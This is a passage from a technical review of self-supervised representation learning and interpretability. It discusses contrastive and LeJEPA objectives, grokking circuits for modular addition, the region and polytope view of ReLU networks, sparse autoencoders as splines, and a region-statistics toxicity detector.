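The pairs also don't explain why different cats end up close together, which is much of what makes self-supervised learning useful. If A and B are cats and we add two views of a truck, the embeddings (1, 1, 1, 1, −2, −2)/√2 and (1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1)/√2 both give the two views of each image the same value, with mean 0 and variance 1 overall. They are equally good optima, although the first groups the two cats and the second groups a cat with the truck.

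*Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) had already offered part of an answer. Its graph contains every view the alterations could produce, so a chain of similar-looking views can connect two different cats. HaoChen and colleagues designed a loss that computes this graph's spectral decomposition. They also proved guarantees on the accuracy of linear probes, and these guarantees carry over from the training sample to new data.

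The rest of the answer probably lies in the network's architecture. *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* (2022) uses simple experiments and theoretical examples to argue that a theory of the loss alone can't explain contrastive learning, because an architecture makes some functions easier to learn than others. In *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* (2022), HaoChen and Ma proved that a network of limited capacity recovers the clusters that suit its architecture and ignores many others. According to *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026), when the training pairs aren't diverse enough, the contrastive loss fails to recover the data's underlying geometry however many examples there are, unless the architecture adds constraints.

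### Why reconstructing pixels gives worse features

An autoencoder learns without labels by compressing an image and rebuilding it. The best linear autoencoder keeps the top eigenvectors of the pixels' covariance matrix, which are the directions in which images vary most. This is also a spectral method, but it uses pixel covariance instead of the relation matrix. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) argued in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that these directions are mostly the wrong ones for recognising objects.

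They filtered every image in TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs, then trained a classifier on the filtered images with labels. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy with only the top directions, which account for 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the bottom directions, which account for 20%. (The two sets overlap slightly.) The bottom directions were therefore more useful for classifying the images, although they matter least for reconstructing them.

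Autoencoders also learn those useful directions last, long after their reconstructions look good. Even a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the embedding contains these directions. On ten ImageNet classes, networks with the same reconstruction error ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90%, depending on whether training included an extra classification signal.

The mismatch was small for images without backgrounds and grew with resolution, background detail and the number of classes. It also depends on how the images are corrupted before the autoencoder reconstructs them. Hiding patches of the image and training the network to fill them in often helped, although the best patch size varied and most masks made results worse on some simple datasets. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, for linear networks, adding Gaussian noise to the pixels has no effect on the later task. The case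 against reconstruction is therefore strongest when the network simply learns to copy realistic photographs pixel by pixel.

### LeJEPA and the shape of the embedding cloud

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) learns to predict the embedding of one view of an input from that of another. Earlier versions avoided collapse with techniques such as a second, slowly updated copy of the network that serves as a teacher. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) replaces these with a single penalty that pushes the embeddings towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with equal spread in every direction.

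Their argument assumes that nobody knows in advance what the embeddings will be used for. When a linear probe is fitted by least squares, the total variance of its estimated coefficients is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over all directions, where λ is the embeddings' variance in that direction. Two directions with variance 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.8 and 0.2 have the same total but give about 5.6, so equal spread is better. The bell shape comes from a separate theorem about nearest-neighbour and kernel predictors. The bias of these predictors grows with how sharply the density of embeddings changes from place to place, and the Gaussian minimises this bias for a given overall spread.

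The penalty, SIGReg, works as follows:

1. Project a batch of embeddings onto many random directions, about 1,000 by default.
2. In each direction, measure how far the projected values are from a standard bell curve. The Epps–Pulley test does this by comparing the average of e^(itx) over the values x with e^(−t²/2), for a range of t.
3. Average the results over the directions and add them to the loss.

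A distribution is an isotropic Gaussian exactly when all its one-dimensional projections are standard bell curves. If step 2 checked only the mean and variance, LeJEPA would become VICReg as the number of directions grew, so it is related to the spectral methods but imposes a stricter condition.

Balestriero and LeCun trained more than 60 architectures this way, and a linear probe on their ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer, reached 79% accuracy on ImageNet. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 85% with probe accuracy, which lets people compare models without labels. On 11,000 galaxy images, small networks trained from scratch beat the much more heavily trained DINOv2 and DINOv3.

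The comparison with I-JEPA, an earlier method, is closer than their statement that LeJEPA wins "consistently" suggests. With all labels available, a LeJEPA model averaged 79.5% across eight datasets, against 78.5% for an I-JEPA model with twice the parameters and three times the training epochs. An improved I-JEPA averaged 80.7%.

Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, dispute both the penalty and its target. They searched for batches of 256 embeddings that fill only some of their 64 dimensions but still pass SIGReg's test. All the batches confined to 48 dimensions passed, as did 90% of those confined to 32. Testing along more random directions didn't help. In the 48-dimensional case, the variance of the projected embeddings itself has a variance of about 0.010 across directions, while sampling noise in a batch of 256 contributes about 0.008.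 A batch of 1,024 cuts that noise to 0.002, and the test then detected the unused dimensions. Embeddings from trained LeJEPA networks also had far fewer effective dimensions than actual ones.

They object to the target because, in an isotropic Gaussian, an embedding's length is independent of its direction. Pulling an image's views together makes the two dependent, because the loss falls most when the model shortens the embeddings of ambiguous images, whose views disagree most. In their test on a 100-class version of ImageNet, SIGReg gave 78.9% accuracy, and a penalty that enforced the Gaussian more closely gave 80.0%. Dropping the independence requirement from that penalty raised accuracy to 81.0%.

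This is good evidence that the full Gaussian isn't the best target for ordinary photographs. It doesn't refute the original theorem, which covers the worst case over all possible tasks, of which natural tasks are a small part. Neither side has overtaken the older methods on ImageNet. In Das and Chaudhari's comparison, their refined penalty reached 78.8% with a large transformer, while iBOT, a teacher-based method, reached 79.8% with a smaller one.

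Other follow-ups differ on whether SIGReg reaches its target. *AV-JEPA* (2026), which applies LeJEPA to sound and video, reports that the penalty fell almost to zero and that the standard deviation of each output rose to about 1. Neither result is strong evidence, because Das and Chaudhari's deficient batches also had a low penalty, and outputs that are copies of one another can each have a standard deviation of 1. *Self-Supervised Pretraining of Molecular Graph Encoders with LeJEPA* (2026) uses a better measure, the effective rank of the covariance matrix, and reports that it rose towards the full dimension. The answer may depend on the data and the batch size. *LocaLeJEPA* (2026) adds that the optimality argument assumes a flat, Euclidean embedding space and does not hold in other spaces.

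### From the optimum to a trained network

In the 2022 work, gradient descent reached the predicted VICReg optimum in two tests with 512 data points. One test adjusted the embeddings directly, without a network, and the other trained a linear network. A deep network trained on millions of photographs stops short of the optimum, and the equivalence theorems don't establish how much of their description applies to such a network.

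In *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove a result for one idealised case. They assume that independent Gaussian variables z, such as an object's position or colour, generate each image, and that ρz plus Gaussian noise generates the related view, with ρ between 0 and 1. Among embeddings whose outputs are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the one that agrees best between views is z itself, up to a rotation or reflection. The proof is again spectral. Between views, a linear function of z has correlation ρ, a purely quadratic one ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³, so any nonlinearity lowers agreement. At ρ = 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73.

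Now let the agreement loss exceed its minimum by δ, and let the covariance matrix differ from the identity by ε. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), the expected squared distance between the embedding and the nearest rotated copy of z is at most

D + (ε + D)²

If each variable has variance 1, then ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.1 give D = 0.1 and a bound of 0.14. Small failures of training therefore cause small errors. Klindt and colleagues consider ε easy to make small in practice, but the uneven embeddings that Das and Chaudhari measured suggest that it can be large, which would make the bound weak. The theorem also requires as many outputs as variables, and nobody knows what the variables are for ordinary photographs.

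This work is most useful to interpretability for predicting what information an embedding keeps. If training paired colour views with grey ones, for instance, one can expect a probe for colour to do badly, and then test that prediction. However, the theory doesn't assign meanings to individual output neurons. Rotating all of SimCLR's optimal embeddings in the example by 45 degrees leaves every inner product unchanged, so the rotated embeddings are just as good, but neither output then stands for a single photograph.

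It also doesn't explain how the network computes the embedding. Two networks could have different weights, features and circuits but the same embedding for each training image. The eigenvectors of G would describe both networks equally well, but wouldn't identify the layer where either one stops distinguishing colour from grey.

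## Regions or circuits as the unit of explanation

Finding where a network stops distinguishing colour from grey requires looking at its internal steps, as circuit researchers do. They try to identify the features a network represents and the algorithm that combines them. A feature is often not a single neuron, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Researchers therefore often look for features as directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if the directions overlap a little, an arrangement called superposition.

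### An algorithm found in the weights

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in detail how a small network does modular addition. They trained a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It generalised after about 10,000 passes through the training data. They found from its weights that it represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation.

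A clock can illustrate the method. To find the time five hours after 9 o'clock:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. The 9 becomes 270 degrees and the 5 becomes 150. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine.
2. Combine them with the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and its counterpart for the sine. The total is 420 degrees, the same position as 60.
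3. Score every possible answer c by cos(60° − 30°c). The highest score is 1, at c = 2.

The wrong answer 3 scores 0.87, close to the score of 1 for the correct answer, 2. Repeating the calculation at 150 degrees per hour gives the answer 2 another score of 1 but the answer 3 a score of −0.87, so their totals are 2 and 0. The trained network separated its answers in this way, using five frequencies.

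Nanda and colleagues found that the matrix from neurons to answers consists almost entirely of cosines and sines at those five frequencies, with a remainder below 0.55% of its size. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. These results are much stronger evidence than a plausible account of what neurons respond to, because they matched the proposed algorithm's predictions about which changes would do damage.

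Knowing the algorithm also let them follow it through training. The network first memorised its examples, then gradually built the rotation circuit, and weight decay finally removed the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in this last phase, which they call cleanup, after the general mechanism had formed.

Networks don't always learn the same circuit for modular addition. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which changing the training settings produced different circuits, and one-layer transformers used far fewer frequencies than simpler networks. But the trigonometric mechanism does recur, and *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in image generators that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

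It also appears in large language models. Goodfire's *A geometric calculator* cites several studies that found numbers arranged on circles in these models, and describes an addition circuit that computes with sets of circles. One feature represents whether a number is odd or even, which helps distinguish 17 from 16 and 18, its close neighbours on the circle for numbers modulo 100. Arithmetic is a favourable case, though, because mathematicians already know the possible algorithms and researchers can check a circuit against them. Researchers can't do this for most of what a language model does.

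### Why the general circuit wins

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use circuits to explain the timing of grokking. They suppose that a network contains a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, both of which fit the training data. The training loss rewards larger output scores for the right answers, while weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. An efficient circuit produces large scores with small weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network memorises first and later comes to rely on the generalising circuit.

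A simulation tested this reasoning by training only the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. When the general table was less efficient than the other, test error never fell. When the two tables were equally fast to learn, test error fell without delay.

In this theory, a memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the dataset grows because it has to store every new example, whereas the general circuit already handles new examples. At some critical size the two are equally efficient. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked would stop generalising if trained further on a dataset well below that size, and that training close to the critical size could produce only partial generalisation. They observed both effects. In one case of partial generalisation, test accuracy rose late and reached only 83%.

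Nobody had reported either effect before, so these are impressive predictions. Humayun and colleagues found experimentally that more data speeds up region migration, but they have no theory that predicts a threshold. However, the circuit efficiency explanation, like norm minimisation, depends on weight decay, so it doesn't explain grokking that occurs without weight decay.

### A subgraph for every region

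Humayun and colleagues connect regions to circuits. In each region, the neurons that are on and the weights between them form a subgraph of the network that computes the region's affine map. In the small network from the first section, crossing the line x1 = x2 adds h2 to the subgraph or removes it. The subgraphs of neighbouring regions generally differ by one neuron, so local complexity indicates how many different subgraphs the network uses near an input.

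On this reading, region migration leaves fewer circuits around the data. Humayun and colleagues think this matches the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described. They also found large areas of the input space where the deeper layers use only one subgraph. *Grokking and the Geometry of Circuit Formation* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) describes the circuits themselves as migrating away from the training data.

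"Circuit" can mean either the subgraph active in one region or the algorithm the whole network carries out. Take a network that adds up the positive numbers in a list of 20, using one ReLU neuron per number. Each neuron can be on or off independently, so there are 2^20 (1,048,576) regions, each with its own subgraph and affine map. Yet the algorithm can be described in one short sentence, and studying the subgraph that adds the third and seventh numbers would reveal very little about it. If all 20 numbers are close to zero, local complexity is 20, even though the computation is simple.

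The same applies to modular addition. The neurons' activity varies periodically with the inputs, so different pairs of numbers switch on different sets of neurons, but the network adds every pair by the same method. An activation pattern shows which parts of the network are in use, but finding out what they compute together takes further work.

Humayun and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives "an exponential number of circuits" in practice, but say the number falls drastically late in training. Their measurements support this near the data. However, region migration also packs region boundaries more tightly around the decision boundary, so the total across the input space may not fall.

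### The polytope lens

Two years earlier, Black and colleagues had brought regions into circuit research, calling them polytopes. They worried about how directions behave when activations are scaled. Doubling a hidden vector in a purely linear network without biases doubles every output score and leaves the answer unchanged, but in a ReLU network it can switch later neurons on or off. When they scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They proposed that the unit of meaning might be a group of neighbouring regions, which usually apply similar affine maps.

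To test this, they clustered hidden activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a kind of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering the activation patterns alone also produced meaningful groups, such as terms for patients in medical trials.

These results show that regions carry meaning, but they don't favour regions over directions. Nearby activations should mean similar things in any reasonably smooth network. Black and colleagues used a standard factorisation method to extract directions from both networks, and those directions mostly had a single meaning too, even across many regions.

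Their second experiment is more specific to regions. For pairs of images, they counted the neurons whose on-or-off state differed and divided that count by the distance between the hidden vectors. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically clear. It grew towards the output and was absent in an untrained network.

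Black and colleagues' third prediction, that a scaled activation would change class where it crossed many boundaries, was only partly correct. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, but when the researchers scaled activations up, the class often changed where there were few boundaries. They were unsure whether the approach's benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

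### What critics of the lens objected to

Readers of the online version pointed out that every ReLU network has regions, even one with random weights, so the mathematics is correct whether or not regions are a natural unit for explaining what a network has learned. The boundary-density experiment partly answers this objection, since the effect appeared only after training. The critics also rejected the idea that directions require a linear network. In their view, directions have meaning before and after each nonlinear step, and the circuit explains how the step turns one set of meaningful directions into another. Modular addition is an example.

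Layer normalisation raises a different problem, because it rescales each vector before a transformer layer uses it. If a vector's meaning depended on its region, rescaling could change that meaning. Rescaling doesn't change a vector's direction, so training should favour meaningful directions. Sharkey, one of the two lead authors, accepted that this was reasonable but replied that the two views can coincide. If every boundary passes through the origin, each region is an unbounded cone, and rescaling a vector never moves it out of its region. Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2023) point out in *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation* that language models such as Llama 2 have no biases in these layers, so their regions have this shape.

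A follow-up post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, reaches a similar conclusion. LayerNorm sends all vectors with the same direction to the same point, so each MLP layer applies the same affine map to all of them.

This settles the question of size, but a layer's effect on one feature can still depend on which other features are present, as a reader of that post observed. For example, the neuron h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) has a boundary through the origin and is on for both (1, 0) and (3, 0). Adding a second feature, (0, 2), to (1, 0) gives (1, 2), which turns the neuron off.

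Normalisation may also matter less than the argument requires. *Small Transformers Don’t Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that fine-tuning can remove it from every GPT-2 model with little increase in loss (0.03 for the largest). However, those models had already learned their features with normalisation, so this doesn't show what they would have learned without it.

The most damaging objection is that regions don't break down into reusable parts. One reader asked how regions would help extract what photographs of sunny days have in common and then combine it with a photograph of a duck. With directions, one can at least try adding a "sunny" vector. Sharkey agreed that this was a major open question and that clustering doesn't answer it. He suggested looking for directions among activation patterns, but expected them to interact, so adding them wouldn't always work.

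### Sparse autoencoders as splines

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) provide reusable parts. An SAE takes a hidden vector x from another network, computes a code z = ρ(W_enc x + b_enc), and reconstructs x as W_dec z + b_dec. The code may have more entries than x, but training or the activation function ρ keeps most of them at zero. In a TopK SAE, for example, ρ keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction that researchers hope corresponds to one feature.

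*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025), which Balestriero co-wrote, analyses SAEs with spline theory. An SAE is affine across inputs that activate the same code entries, so it has regions like any other spline. For a TopK SAE, these regions form a power diagram, as those of an ordinary layer do. Each feature's row of W_enc is its centre, and an input activates the K features whose centres have the smallest adjusted distances from it. Four features with K = 2 give up to six regions, but each region uses two of the same four directions.

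This sharing makes an SAE less accurate than it could be, but lets each entry of its code keep the same meaning in every region. Budd and colleagues prove that the most accurate piecewise affine autoencoder would treat each region separately, storing the average of the data there and the directions in which that data varies most. The same entry of its code would then mean unrelated things in different regions. On 100 points in three clusters, a TopK SAE reconstructed the data better than replacing each point by its cluster's centre, but worse than storing both the centre and one direction for each cluster.

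So regions and reusable features are compatible. The theorem shows that the SAE shares its directions across regions, but not that a person would recognise what those directions stand for. Evidence on whether people can recognise them has become more mixed. Budd and colleagues recount that in 2024 researchers extracted millions of features from the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that could make the model talk about the bridge incessantly. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that SAEs did worse than linear probes on a practical task, and suggested that the field had over-invested in SAEs. Another group found that SAE features from transformers with random weights scored about as well on automated interpretability tests as features from trained ones, which parallels the critics' point about regions in untrained networks.

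Features may also be curved. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* argues that a single direction captures only part of a curved structure, and describes three ways in which sets of directions can represent the whole. On the clock, the horizontal and vertical positions of the hand are two directions. For a hand of length 1, the vertical position is the cosine of the hand's angle from 12, which is 0.5 at both 2 o'clock and 10 o'clock. The circle appears only when the two directions are considered together, so Goodfire built a method that looks for such structures without labels.

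Budd and colleagues also used their analysis to design a training method, PAM-SGD. It alternates between using gradient descent to adjust the encoder, which determines the regions, and using least squares to solve exactly for the best decoder. On MNIST it gave much lower test error than ordinary training, especially with 1% to 25% of the data. They also tried it on activations from the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, with 4,096 code entries. With ReLU it again did better, most clearly when data was scarce, and made the codes about 15% sparser.

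With TopK on Gemma, the method's test error diverged for small K, and even at K = 320 and K = 640 the method did worse than ordinary training. The divergence at small K is a serious limitation because small K gives the short codes that are easiest to interpret. The theory doesn't rule out such failures, since its convergence proof assumes that each encoder step finds an exact optimum, which gradient descent only approximates.

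### A toxicity detector built from regions

Region statistics can be useful even when nobody has interpreted the regions. Balestriero and colleagues used them to detect toxic text. They ran each text through a language model and computed seven numbers at each layer. Four are the mean, minimum, maximum and standard deviation of the share of neurons that are on for each token (a word or part of a word). The other three are the minimum, mean and standard deviation of each token's distance to the nearest region boundary. Llama2-7B has 32 layers, which gives 224 numbers per text. A simple classifier then learned to separate toxic from harmless texts using these numbers.

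They compared this with six public toxicity classifiers, scoring each detector by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic text above a random harmless one.

| Detector | AUC (%) | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B, all layers | 99.18 | 0.061 |
| Mistral-7B, all layers | 98.45 | 0.066 |
| Llama2-7B, first three layers | 94.68 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, first three layers | 93.73 | 0.006 |
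| s-nlp, the best existing classifier | 82.08 | 0.008 |
| unitary, the weakest | 65.20 | 0.008 |

The paper's text gives 95.68 for the three-layer Llama detector, but its table gives 94.68, which matches the paper's stated gain of 12.6 points over the best rival.

The margin is large, but the benchmark may overstate the method's advantage. Many of the toxic examples are ordinary documents with a toxic sentence inserted at a random position. A detector could score well on them by flagging any out-of-place sentence, toxic or not. Inserting harmless sentences in the same way would test for this. The spline classifier was also trained on this mixture of sources, whereas the models it was compared with were off-the-shelf and built for other data.

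The results on Jigsaw, a public contest to classify Wikipedia comments, avoid the problem of inserted sentences. Features from Llama2-7B scored 99.88%, compared with 98.85% for the best contest entry. Features from Llama2-70B, a model ten times larger, did no better, at 99.86%. In a separate test on part of the contest's training data, a linear classifier using Llama2-7B features and 10% of the training labels averaged 86.30%.

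These comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, so they don't show how the detector would compare with classifiers built on current language models. Balestriero and colleagues expect such heavily averaged statistics to suit coarse tasks best. Averaging over tokens and neurons discards information about which neurons were active for which words, so the detector can flag a document but not identify the offending sentence or the features the model used to represent it.
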